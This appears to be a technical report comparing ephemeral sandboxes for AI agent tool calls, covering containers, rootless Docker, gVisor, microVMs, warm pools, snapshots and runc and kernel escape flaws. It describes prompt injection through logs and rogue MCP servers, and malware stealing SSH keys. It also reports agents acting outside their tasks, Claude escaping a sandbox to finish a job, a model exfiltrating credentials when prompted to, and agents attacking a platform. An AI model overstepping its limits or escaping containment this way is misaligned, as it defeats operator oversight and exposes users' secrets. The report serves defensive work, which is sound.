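# Sandboxes for Individual AI Agent Tool Calls: Ephemeral Containers, Rootless Runtimes, gVisor and MicroVMs Compared

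## What can go wrong in a tool call, and what a sandbox can limit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by requesting actions and reading the results. Each request is a tool call, such as running a shell command, executing a Python snippet, or installing a package. The model only produces text, and ordinary software on a host machine carries out the request. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits the damage a harmful command can do. An ephemeral sandbox exists for one call or one short task, and the agent's software destroys it afterwards. The usual ways to build one on Linux are ordinary containers, rootless containers, gVisor, and microVMs such as Firecracker and Kata Containers.

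### One package installation

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature to a web application. The agent picks a library and runs `npm install`, which fetches JavaScript packages and their dependencies. One package several levels down the dependency tree has an install script, a small program that runs during installation, normally to compile something. This script reads the developer's SSH keys, which let the developer log in to servers and code repositories without a password, and sends them to a machine on the internet. It then changes a file in the project so that its code will run again the next time somebody opens the project.

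If the tool runs with the agent's own rights, nothing stops any of this. On Linux, a program normally inherits the user account of whatever started it. The developer started the agent, the agent started npm, and npm started the script, so the script runs under the developer's account. The operating system lets it read the key file because the file belongs to the developer, and it can access the network and the project folder for the same reason. The script doesn't need to exploit a flaw or guess a password. The installation may well finish normally, in which case the agent goes on to its next step.

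Real malware comes close to this. In August 2026 Microsoft described an attack on more than 400 npm packages. The malicious code typically ran before installation had finished, searched the machine for credentials, including SSH keys, and sent what it found to the attackers, encrypted. On a developer's workstation it detached itself from the installation and kept running. It could also use stolen GitHub credentials to add files to the settings folders that Claude and Visual Studio Code read in a repository, so that using either program later would start it again.

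npm has since become harder to abuse in this way. From version 12, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), the install scripts of dependencies run only if somebody explicitly allows them. GitHub, which owns npm, had called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as The Hacker News (2026) reported. So the example now needs an older npm or an approval. Approvals are not hard to come by. Several popular packages still rely on their install scripts, GitHub notes, and the documentation of npm lists a single command that approves every pending script at once. An agent with a broken build in front of it might simply run that command. The new default also does nothing about malicious code in the ordinary part of a package, a gap that heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues* points out. Such code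 runs when the agent first tests the application, and it can do the same damage then.

### How a tool turns hostile

A poisoned dependency is one of several routes. Another is prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains instructions and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The text can be in a web page or a support ticket. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a paper on agents that manage clusters of servers, Podala Narasimha (2026) gives the example of a single crafted line in a log file.

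A tool server can also be malicious. Many agents get tools from separate programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and whoever controls such a server can change the tool descriptions the model reads or the results it gets back. Endor Labs, a software security company, analysed npm malware that added a rogue MCP server to several coding assistants to trick the assistants into reading SSH keys and sending them out.

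A tool call can go wrong without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took well-meant actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1%. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that its Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a job.

The user can also be the weak point. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says that a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect because the instruction came from the user, and that a human contractor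 given the same script would have done the same.

Developers try to stop each of these causes at its source, with some success. On one test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 adaptive tries. Asking the user first works less well. People approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts Claude Code showed them, and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Anthropic's automatic replacement for those prompts still lets through about 17% of overeager actions.

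A sandbox can block a harmful action without identifying its cause. The request to open the key file looks the same to the operating system whether a stranger's web page, a package publisher or a model's mistake caused it. If the sandbox contains no key file, the request fails in every case. Rashidi argues that a successful injection gains the attacker nothing if the execution layer refuses the action. Podala Narasimha goes further, assuming that the attacker controls every tool the agent chooses and every argument it passes, and asks what the infrastructure still prevents.

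That assumption is far too pessimistic for most calls. It does little harm as long as the limits don't interfere with the work, but sometimes they do. For example, a rule that keeps a malicious script from reading SSH keys also blocks a code upload that needs those keys, even when the developer asked for the upload.

### Kernels, system calls and virtual machines

How well a sandbox contains a program depends mostly on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, processes and devices. A process is a running program with its own area of memory. It can calculate on its own, but to use the disk or the network it has to make a system call, a request that the kernel checks and then carries out. The install script opened the key file, connected to an address and wrote to a project file, all through system calls.

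Because the kernel does this work for every program, it has access to everything on the machine. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) calls it "a very privileged component" that can reach the user's other files and browser history. A bug in the code that handles system calls can therefore give the calling program some of that access. In one well-known case, Dirty Cow, a race condition in the Linux kernel's memory management let an ordinary program gain control of memory that belonged to the system, until a kernel update fixed it. Bugs in the system call interface are easy to fix once found, but they are also the most common form of exploit, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. The more of the kernel a program can call on, the more such bugs it might reach. Security engineers call that exposed part of the kernel the attack surface.

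A tool call can do harm within its reach or through an escape. Its *reach* is everything it can read, change or contact without breaking out of its sandbox, so it can steal a key stored inside the sandbox without an escape. An *escape* happens when code in a sandbox gains unauthorized access to the host or to another sandbox.

A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with help from the processor. It runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside it. A program on the host gives the guest kernel a virtual disk and a virtual network card. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape, the attacker needs another flaw in the virtual devices or in the host software beneath them.

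The four designs differ most in whose kernel code the untrusted program talks to directly.

| Design | What answers the program's system calls | What usually stands between the program and the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host kernel's own checks |
| Rootless container | The host's kernel | The same checks, with container software that has no administrator rights |
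| gVisor | The Sentry, an ordinary program that reimplements Linux | The Sentry, then the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel | The guest kernel, then the virtual devices and the host's virtualization code |

Containers use kernel features called namespaces and seccomp filters to restrict what a program sees and which system calls it may make, but the same kernel both enforces these limits and handles the calls. The gVisor developers say a program confined this way is "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a rival product to promote, but this weakness in the design is hard to dispute. They say an attacker in gVisor has to defeat both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

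The table is not a complete ranking. According to gVisor's security documentation, a virtual machine's safety depends heavily on what the host exposes to it, and the code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call. All four designs also run the program on the real processor, so none by itself stops attacks such as Spectre, which read secrets through side effects of the hardware.

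### A simple damage model

For a call that has turned hostile, reach and escape combine like this:

**Expected damage = damage within reach + (probability of escape × damage on the host)**

"Damage on the host" means the additional harm that an escape makes possible. Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The formula covers the damage. The overall risk is the whole right-hand side multiplied by the chance that a call turns hostile. Model training and input filters reduce that chance.

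A fresh, short-lived sandbox limits the damage the install script can do. The script finds no files left over from earlier calls, and the project file it changed disappears with the sandbox unless someone copies it out. A short life doesn't protect the keys, since the script can send them out within a second of starting. It probably does little to prevent escape either, because an attacker who already has a working exploit seldom needs long.

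Narrow permissions lower the same term, usually by much more. The script cannot steal keys that are not in the sandbox or send data to an address the sandbox blocks. Both restrictions are needed, because Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that a compromised agent could send out SSH keys if the network is not isolated, and could tamper with the system to regain network access if files are not isolated.

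A stronger boundary, such as a guest kernel in place of a shared one, lowers the probability of escape but does not change the first term. If a microVM has an open network connection and access to the developer's home folder, code inside it can steal the keys as easily as code running without a sandbox. The last factor, damage on the host, falls if the host holds nothing valuable or if escaped code has few rights there. Limiting those rights is the main purpose of rootless containers.

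Invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose losing the keys does 100 units of damage, losing the rest of the host does another 1,000, and one hostile call in 1,000 escapes. The expected damage from a hostile call is then 100 + 1 = 101. Making the boundary ten times as strong reduces that only to 100.1, while keeping the original boundary and taking the keys out of the sandbox reduces it to 1.5, assuming 0.5 units of other damage are still in reach. The stronger boundary is worth much only after the keys are removed, when it cuts the expected damage from 1.5 to 0.6.

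Nobody can measure the probability of escape precisely, and the risk is correlated across calls because it depends on whether the attacker has a flaw that works against the kernel version in use. A flaw that works once will probably work on every host with the same software. The average loss also hides the severity of the worst case. A company that could survive a hundred small leaks might not survive one escape that costs as much as all of them combined.

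### Laptops, shared services and skilled agents

On a developer's own machine, the first term dominates. Wang and Zheng (2026) describe this setting in *Sandlock*, a paper on a lightweight sandbox for agent commands. The untrusted code runs next to the developer's editor, SSH keys and source code, and it needs the network for legitimate work. A single task may start dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each becomes noticeable. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel and leave kernel flaws out of scope, which effectively sets the probability of escape to zero. That assumption is defensible while the code can reach the keys, because it can then steal them without a kernel exploit, but it becomes weaker as the sandbox restricts what the code can reach. Rootless containers also help less here than one might expect, because escaped code would often run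 under the developer's own account, with access to the keys.

A service that runs code for many customers faces nearly the opposite problem. Each sandbox can start almost empty, so an attacker inside it can reach little, but an escape could expose everyone else on the machine. The attacker may also be a customer, who can submit hostile code directly without tricking a model. If damage on the host is 1,000,000 units in the example above, the same one-in-1,000 chance of escape adds 1,000 units of expected damage, and the boundary becomes the priority for spending. gVisor (2019) used this case to explain why a sandbox is needed, because a compromise exposes customer data when ordinary containers from different customers share a machine. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on separate infrastructure. Anthropic says its concern there is to protect its own systems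 and to protect customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no access to the user's own files and no permanent workspace.

The third threat model is an agent that is good at finding software flaws. The probability of escape then depends on the agent as well as the sandbox, so a new model release can raise it even if the sandbox stays the same. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described an Anthropic model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, the model found a memory-corruption flaw in a production virtual machine monitor, the host program that supplies a virtual machine's devices, through which a guest could attack its host. Rashidi's survey also covers a benchmark in which frontier models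 found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately placed in containers, so the result is better evidence about poorly configured containers than about well-maintained ones.

Agents have also caused harm outside the laboratory. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

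A boundary's past record is a poor guide to how likely such an agent is to escape, because most of that record comes from human attackers with limited time. It makes sense for operators to also limit the damage an escape could do, by running the agent on a host with no credentials and no other customers.

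## The life of a sandbox that serves one call

An agent's controller is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. When each call gets its own sandbox, the controller picks a policy for the tool, creates the sandbox, supplies the inputs, runs the command under limits, collects the output and destroys the sandbox. Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' containers, does much of this with one command, `sandbox do`, which an agent in a Cloud Run container can use to run code in a sandbox alongside it. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) announced the feature as a public preview in July 2026.

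### One call, step by step

Suppose the model calls a tool to run a Python script that adds up a spreadsheet. The controller first looks up what this tool may do. The script needs one file, no network and no credentials, and it should finish within seconds. The model should not be able to influence this lookup. In Cloud Run, for example, the option `--allow-egress` gives a sandbox outbound network access, so a prompt injection can turn it on if the model writes the whole command line. The controller prevents this by writing the options itself and taking only the script from the model.

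The controller and whatever stores its policies have to stay trusted. That is easier if hostile code never runs on the same machine. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes Anthropic hosting the model and the agent's control loop while tool calls run in a microVM the customer controls. A local controller needs more care. BoxLite, which makes software that can run each call in a fresh microVM, warns that its example tool server sits outside the sandbox and that anything that can connect to it can run commands. Whoever installs it has to add authentication and rate limits.

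Next, the launcher creates the sandbox. In Cloud Run it starts with no outbound network access, none of the agent's environment variables (named settings that often hold passwords) and no access to the metadata server, from which cloud programs obtain credentials. It gets a read-only view of the files in the agent's container, so that the script can use the Python installation there. This is convenient but a little risky, because the script can also read any password stored in an ordinary configuration file, even though sandboxes have no access to secrets by default, according to Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run*. The container image must also come from a trustworthy source, since a tampered image would put hostile code into every sandbox built from it. Podala Narasimha identifies the image by a fingerprint of its exact contents, so that nobody can swap it unnoticed.

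The controller then supplies the spreadsheet, either by copying it in or by mounting an outside folder so that it appears inside the sandbox. A read-only mount keeps the script from changing the original. The script can reach anything copied in, so a program that copies the whole home folder defeats the policy. Google Cloud also advises against passing in secrets as environment variables, because processes in the sandbox might see them.

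While the script runs, its containment depends on the host's kernel, the Sentry or the virtual machine monitor, according to the design. The time limit must also be outside the script's control. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run sandbox CLI reference* lists no option for one, so the controller has to keep time itself. It can name the sandbox at the start and forcibly delete it when the time is up. The reference lists no option for a memory limit per sandbox either. Sandboxes share the processor time and memory of the agent's own instance, according to Google Cloud's *Configure sandboxes for services*, so a script that keeps claiming memory could probably crash the agent too. Podala Narasimha's sample configuration for Kubernetes avoids this by capping each sandbox at one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage.

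When the script ends, the controller reads the printed output and copies out any files it expects. Because all of this comes from untrusted code, the program that unpacks the files has to reject names and links that lead outside the intended folder. It also needs a size limit, or a hostile script could fill the host's disk without escaping the sandbox.

Finally, the launcher deletes the sandbox, and the controller should check that it has. Google Cloud's guide says `sandbox do` deletes the sandbox "after successful execution", while the command reference says the sandbox is "destroyed after exit", which leaves some doubt about whether it is deleted when a command fails. Deletion also destroys evidence, and although Cloud Run automatically logs when each sandbox starts and exits, the script's output reaches the logs only if the controller forwards it.

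### What disposal removes and what it can't undo

Disposing of the sandbox ends any process that the call left running in the background, as the npm malware did. It also removes planted files that the controller hasn't copied out and altered settings, such as a package manager redirected to a different download server. Nothing from one user's call remains in the sandbox for the next user's. Podala Narasimha warns that keeping a sandbox across users lets one session contaminate another.

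Deleting the sandbox doesn't undo the script's effects outside it. If the script sent out a key, somebody has to revoke it. If it deleted a cloud database or published a package, that change remains. Rashidi's survey includes a sandbox that wraps an agent's actions in reversible transactions and achieved a 100% rollback rate in its developers' own evaluation. Such rollback can presumably restore only the state that the sandbox controls.

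Output is a subtler problem because it stays in the model's conversation after the sandbox is deleted. If a poisoned test suite prints an instruction to upload the project somewhere, the controller deletes the sandbox but passes the instruction to the model, which may then request a new sandbox for the upload. Files that the controller copies out can also do harm later, when a program on the host opens or runs them.

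### How long a sandbox should live

A sandbox can serve one call, all calls to one tool, a session (one continuous piece of work for one user), or everything an agent does over its lifetime.

| One sandbox per | What a hostile call can read or tamper with inside it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Its own inputs and outputs | Every call needs a start, and the controller has to carry state over |
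| Tool | Leftovers and later calls of the same tool | Tools that work on the same files need a way to share them |
| Session | Leftovers and later calls of every tool in the session | The sandbox needs the permissions of all the tools |
| Agent | The same, across sessions and perhaps users | A single infection can last for weeks |

If all fifty calls in a session share one sandbox and the twentieth runs malicious code, that code can read what the previous nineteen calls left behind and interfere with the remaining thirty. Giving each call its own sandbox prevents the code from doing either directly.

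Sharing a sandbox between tools causes a separate problem, because the sandbox then needs the combined permissions of all of them. Suppose an agent has a web-search tool and a shell. The search tool needs the internet but no files, while the shell needs the source code and perhaps a password for the company's package server, but not the open internet. A sandbox that serves both has the code, the password and the internet connection. A malicious web page that exploits a bug in the search tool's page reader can then get at the source code, and a malicious shell command can send the code anywhere. With separate sandboxes, an attacker who takes over the page reader finds no code or password to steal, and the shell can't contact arbitrary servers.

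Running the search and shell tools in two sandboxes doesn't separate them completely, because the model reads the search results and then writes the shell commands. IsolateGPT, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, lets an agent's components interact only through defined interfaces with permissions, and adds less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. Another, PORTICO, issues permissions that expire and withdraws them as soon as the subtask that needed them is complete, which gives a long session some of the benefit of short-lived sandboxes.

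Keeping one sandbox for a whole session is a common compromise. Podala Narasimha recommends it, and AWS describes its Lambda MicroVMs service similarly. A customer starts a microVM for a user session or a job, the service suspends it when it is idle, and the customer terminates it at the end.

Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) compares two sandboxes, one long-lived and one disposable, that the software company built into a single tool for running an agent's Python code. The long-lived one is a rootless container that stays up between calls, so the agent can fetch data in one call and analyse it in the next. It has no network and a read-only file system. API keys stay on the host, which adds them when it forwards a request to an outside service, so code in the container can use the service but can't copy the key. The disposable one runs Python in WebAssembly, a format for executing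 compiled code in a restricted environment, originally inside web browsers. It starts a new process for each call and loses everything in memory when the call ends.

The container takes about 2 seconds to start but starts only once, while the WebAssembly process takes about 0.7 seconds to start for every call, so the container is faster overall from the third call. Red Hat considers the container better for almost every use and keeps the WebAssembly process for machines without container software.

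The disposable version also had a weaker boundary at first. A flaw in the connection between the Python environment and the JavaScript program hosting it gave sandboxed code access to the host's files, network and processes. Red Hat fixed this by disabling the connection before the agent's code runs and rejecting code that tries to import it. Until then, the long-lived container was probably safer, despite what earlier calls left behind in it.

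### Keeping work between disposable calls

A coding agent may edit a file in one call, compile the program in the next and test it in a third. If each call has its own sandbox, the edited file has to be stored outside those sandboxes.

The simplest place to keep files between calls is a mounted workspace, a folder outside the sandboxes that every sandbox in the series can read and write. Changes to the folder, including harmful ones, take effect immediately and remain after the sandbox is deleted.

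A copy-on-write layer lets the controller wait until the call ends to decide whether to keep its changes. The sandbox reads the original files but writes every change to a separate layer, which the controller then either commits, applying the changes, or discards. Cloud Run works this way if the controller allows writing. It holds changes in a temporary layer in memory and discards them by default. The controller can save the changed files as an archive with `--export-tar` and unpack them into the next sandbox with `--import-tar`.

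The controller can inspect the archive between calls. For example, it might reject a change to the project's editor settings if the call was only supposed to compile the program. Without such a check, a file that malware planted during the first call will reappear in the second sandbox, even though that sandbox is new.

Rashidi's survey describes research on saving and undoing an agent's changes with lower overhead and more precision. YoloFS builds staged changes into the file system, so a user can correct an agent's mistakes from a snapshot. DeltaBox saves only the difference between one state and the next, and can roll back in a few milliseconds. At that speed, a controller could save a checkpoint before every call. A person or a rule must still determine which changes to keep, which is hard when malicious code looks much like the rest of a large edit.

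An archive of files doesn't preserve running programs or variables in memory. An agent that needs a web server to stay up while it tests a page can start a background sandbox in Cloud Run and send several commands to it. This is a per-session sandbox again, so later commands run with whatever earlier ones left behind.

### Warm pools

Creating a sandbox from nothing causes a delay called a cold start. A warm pool avoids most of this delay by starting sandboxes in advance and keeping them running. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project, provides warm pools for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes (2026) puts the delay at about a second for a new pod, which is a group of one or more containers that run together. With a warm pool, the agent's software submits a claim and receives a pod that is already running.

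Kubernetes' *Overview* describes Agent Sandbox as a manager of sandboxes that leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor or Kata Containers. Red Hat (2026), which offers its own build, notes that Kata and warm pools are independent options. An installation of Agent Sandbox may therefore run ordinary containers, so readers can infer little about the strength of the boundary from the name alone.

Kubernetes developers designed Agent Sandbox mainly for long-running workspaces, but it can also run single commands. Crabbox's *Agent Sandbox Provider* describes how Crabbox, a tool for running commands remotely, claims a sandbox from the pool, copies in the local code repository, runs the command and, by default, deletes the claim afterwards.

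A claimed sandbox leaves the pool for good, according to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, and the pool starts a replacement. Cleaning used sandboxes and returning them to the pool could save time, but destroying them is more secure because it removes any planted files and hidden processes that a cleaning program might miss.

If an operator updates the template, say to install a security fix, Agent Sandbox by default leaves unused sandboxes that are already waiting as they are, so the next few calls may get the old version. The `Recreate` setting replaces those sandboxes immediately.

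A claim that sets its own environment variables gets a cold start, because the variables have to be in place before the pod starts. So does a claim that requests its own disk volume. Operators can attach storage to a waiting pod by other means, but Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* notes that this requires a helper program with elevated privileges on the host machines, which is one more component to trust. Kubernetes warns that its version of this workaround can't use the normal limits to enforce a storage quota for each agent, so one agent could fill the disk for all the others.

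Two other defaults suit long-running work better than single calls. Templates let sandboxes contact the public internet and block only internal addresses and the metadata server, so the npm script could still send out what it stole. An operator must supply an empty list of permitted destinations to match Cloud Run's default. Sandboxes also have no expiry time unless somebody sets one. When a directly created sandbox expires, Kubernetes deletes the pod but by default keeps the sandbox's record and any disk volumes that belong to it. The files remain until the record is deleted, which the `Delete` policy does automatically.

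### Snapshots and identical clones

A snapshot is a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory and files. A sandbox restored from it continues from that moment, with its programs already loaded. Kubernetes' *Snapshots* covers two uses in Agent Sandbox. An agent can suspend its sandbox and later resume it from its own snapshot, which brings back the session's work and any malware that was running. An operator can also prepare one sandbox and use its snapshot for every new member of a warm pool. Each call then gets a clean start, but the sandboxes all begin with the same memory and files.

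*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes two problems with cloning from snapshots. Saving memory also saves the cryptographic secrets in it, and cloning duplicates values that should be unique.

A program produces random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If two clones have the same seed, they can produce the same encryption key, and a customer who controls one clone might learn the key of another. Clones may also share a memory layout. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) points out that this weakens address randomization, a defence that places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. The paper suggests making new snapshots periodically.

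Part of the remedy is to let software inside a virtual machine detect that the machine has been cloned or restored to an earlier state. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies an identifier that changes whenever either happens, so that the software can choose a new seed. Linux uses it to reseed the kernel's random number generator. Chalios (2022) pointed out in *#snapsafe* that this did not change the generators inside other programs, or any identifiers those programs had already created.

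Application developers still have to deal with those. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells users of Lambda MicroVMs to create identifiers, secrets and random values only after a clone has started. AWS provides a hook, code that runs at that point, to reset any created earlier. It also supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, that works safely with snapshots.

Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* gives similar instructions for its managed Kubernetes service. A restored pod automatically gets a new network address and hostname, but the application has to renew its random seeds, and encryption keys and certificates from before the snapshot need replacing. Environment variables are harder to handle because programs keep copies in memory that the sandbox software can't reliably find. A restored pod may therefore still contain an old password that the operator has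 since changed. It is safer to take the shared snapshot after Python and its libraries load but before any passwords or user files enter the sandbox, then add those to each clone separately.

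## Ordinary and rootless containers: isolation on a shared kernel

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes to which a program called a runtime has applied several separate restrictions. The kernel has no single object that represents a container. Docker, the best-known container software, and many Kubernetes installations use a runtime named runc. The runtime starts from an image, which is an archive of the files available inside the container, such as a small Linux system with Node.js and npm. How well a container isolates its processes depends on which restrictions are on and whether the shared kernel enforces them correctly.

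### Building a container from its parts

Each part affects the malicious `npm install` from the start of the report differently.

**Namespaces** give a group of processes its own version of something that the whole machine normally shares. A mount namespace has its own file tree, which the runtime fills from the image and any folders the controller mounts. The install script won't find the developer's SSH keys in the usual place unless the controller has mounted the home folder. A process namespace hides the host's other programs, so the script can't read passwords from the editor's environment variables. It also helps with cleanup, because the kernel kills everything in the namespace when its first process exits. A network namespace has its own network interfaces, and a script in one with no outside connection can't send anything out. But npm has to download packages, so this container has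 a connection, which the script can also use.

**Control groups**, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory a group of processes can use and how many processes it can start. If the script mines cryptocurrency or keeps starting copies of itself, these limits confine the slowdown to the container. They don't stop it from stealing a key, since copying one takes almost no processor time or memory.

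Linux divides the power of root, the administrator account, into about forty **capabilities**, which permit actions such as loading kernel modules or configuring the network. Many images run their programs as root, so the install script may well run as root inside the container. Docker removes most capabilities by default. The script can still change the owner of a file in the container, but it can't mount the host's disk or load code into the kernel.

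A **seccomp filter** is a short program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call to allow or refuse it, based on the call's number and arguments. Docker's default filter refuses several dozen rarely needed calls. This may not hinder the install script, because the filter has to allow the calls that npm itself uses to open files, start programs and contact servers. The filter is more useful against an escape, since the script can't exploit a flaw in a call that the filter refuses. It can't protect an individual file, because a program passes a file name to the kernel as a memory address, and the filter can't read the name stored there.

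A **read-only root filesystem** stops the script from replacing npm or Node.js with an altered copy that a later call in the same container would run. The project folder stays writable because npm installs packages there, so the script's change to the project file still succeeds.

### Running containers without root

In a standard Docker installation, a background program called the daemon creates the containers. It runs as root because mounting file systems and adding network devices on the host requires root's capabilities. A controller with access to the daemon can request a container with the host's whole disk mounted in it, so this access is roughly equivalent to root access. Docker's *Rootless mode* avoids this by running both the daemon and the containers under an ordinary account. Its stated purpose is to reduce the damage from flaws in the daemon and the runtime.

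Rootless mode relies on user namespaces. According to the Linux manual's *user_namespaces(7)*, a process can have different user IDs inside and outside a user namespace, and can have full privileges inside while being an ordinary user outside. Those privileges apply only to resources that belong to the namespace.

Suppose a developer with user ID 1000 starts a rootless daemon. A launcher first creates a user namespace, which Linux normally allows any user to do, and receives every capability inside it. *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces* (Kerrisk, 2023) shows that such a process has all capabilities even before its user ID is mapped, when the ID appears as the placeholder 65534.

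The launcher then sets up the mapping. The developer's ID, 1000, becomes 0 in the namespace, which is root's number. One ID is not enough, because the files and services in an image often belong to several users. The administrator therefore reserves a block of unused IDs for the developer in a file named `/etc/subuid`. If the block has 65,536 IDs and starts at 100000, the mapping for every container ID from 1 to 65,536 is:

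**host ID = 100000 + container ID − 1**

Container user 1 is host user 100000, and container user 1000 is host user 100999. Two small helper programs, `newuidmap` and `newgidmap`, run with raised privileges to check the reservation and write the user and group mappings. The daemon runs without raised privileges.

Inside the user namespace, the launcher has the capabilities to create the other namespaces and start the daemon in them, but it can't add a network device on the host. Rootless containers therefore use user-mode networking, in which an ordinary host process such as slirp4netns takes the container's packets and opens the matching connections itself. Rootless Containers, a project that documents these tools, describes slirp4netns as faster than the alternative VPNKit. User-mode networking adds little overhead, according to TechTarget, but the host process handles packets from untrusted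 code, so a bug in it could let that code escape the container.

Docker warns that resource limits work in rootless mode only with the newer version of cgroups and with systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. Without both, rootless Docker ignores the options for processor, memory and process limits. Even with both, ordinary users can by default usually limit only memory and the number of processes. An operator who relies on a limit should test it by running a harmless program that exceeds it.

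Docker also offers a compromise called `userns-remap`, in which the daemon still runs as root but every ID in a container maps to an unprivileged ID on the host. The table shows which host user an escaped process would run as, using the same block of reserved IDs for both modes.

| Setup | The daemon runs as | Container root is, on the host | Container user 1000 is, on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
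| Ordinary Docker | root | root | user 1000, the developer |
| Docker with `userns-remap` | root | user 100000 | user 101000 |
| Rootless Docker | user 1000, the developer | user 1000, the developer | user 100999 |

A process that escapes from an ordinary container as root has in practice taken over the machine. It may lack some capabilities at first, but root owns most of the system's files, and changing one of those files is usually enough to gain the missing capabilities. It can then read every user's data and enter every other container.

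If a process running as root in a rootless container escapes, it gets the permissions of the developer's account. It can read the SSH keys and source code and arrange to start again at the next login, but it can't change the operating system or open other users' private files. Compared with an ordinary container, this limits the damage a lot on a shared server but only a little on a single-user laptop. Running the daemon from a separate account that owns nothing else would prevent most of the remaining damage.

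Another remedy is to run the tool as an ordinary user inside the rootless container, so that a process that escapes runs only as user 100999, who owns nothing outside the containers. But files the tool writes to a mounted project folder also belong to user 100999, and the developer may be unable to edit them. Such ID mismatches are a common reason for running tools as container root instead.

### Faults in the runtime while it prepares a container

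The runtime has to build the restricted environment before the restrictions apply. It uses its own privileges to process an image and settings that may come from an attacker, and mistakes during this setup have repeatedly led to container escapes.

In January 2024, runc 1.1.12 fixed CVE-2024-21626, a flaw that left a handle to a host directory open for the process runc was starting. A mount namespace controls which files a process can find by name, but it doesn't close a handle that is already open, so a malicious image could gain access to the host's files. Rootless mode limits the damage from a flaw like this because the host's file permissions still apply to code that escapes. That code can still read whatever the developer can read, including the keys in the npm example.

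Three more flaws followed in November 2025. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) explains that all three involve `/proc`, a folder of virtual files through which the kernel reports its state and accepts settings. Some of those settings control the whole host, and runc is supposed to keep containers from writing to them. In CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, runc failed to verify what it was mounting, and a race condition could leave such a setting writable from inside the container. In CVE-2025-52881, an attacker could redirect a write that runc itself was making. Each flaw could let an attacker fully escape the container or crash the host.

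The fixes, more than 20 patches in all, are in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. The runc developers no longer support version 1.1 and did not patch it. Linux distributions such as Ubuntu shipped the fixes in their own packages (*USN-7851-1*, 2025). Sarai found similar flaws in two other runtimes, crun and youki.

To exploit any of the three flaws, an attacker must influence the mount settings used to start the container. A package that npm downloads into a container that is already running cannot do that, provided the controller wrote the settings and chose a trustworthy image. But Dockerfiles, the instructions Docker follows to build images, can also contain mount settings. A coding agent can therefore easily lose this protection by cloning an unknown repository and building its image, which lets a stranger influence the runtime. Such builds need a stronger sandbox than the agent's routine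 commands do.

A user namespace blocks the two mounting flaws as long as the host's root user isn't mapped into the container, because the dangerous settings belong to host root and container root is then a different user. Running the tool as an ordinary user inside the container also blocks them. The redirected write hardly depends on which user the container's processes run as, because runc does the writing. Sarai recommends rootless containers for this flaw. They "will block most of the inadvertent writes" because runc itself has fewer rights. By the same reasoning, `userns-remap` should protect less well, since runc still runs as root. AppArmor and SELinux, which add per-program access rules to Linux, can't stop the full version of this attack.

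Flaws like these led the developers of LXC, an older container system, to regard containers without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure. They therefore don't count an escape from one as a security bug. Sarai calls the policy understandable.

### Flaws in the kernel

Rootless mode offers no such protection when the flaw is in the kernel. The kernel stores each process's user ID and capabilities in its own memory, along with the mappings of user namespaces. Code that can corrupt this memory through a faulty system call may be able to become root on the host, whatever ID it started with, an attack known as *local privilege escalation*.

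Several flaws of this kind became public in quick succession in 2026. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was a logic flaw that attackers could reach through the kernel's encryption interface. Bugcrowd, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, says an AI system found the flaw in about an hour from a single prompt, and that it affected Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE systems. Techzine reports that a related flaw, Dirty Frag, became public soon afterwards, and that another, Fragnesia, followed just after organizations had patched Dirty Frag.

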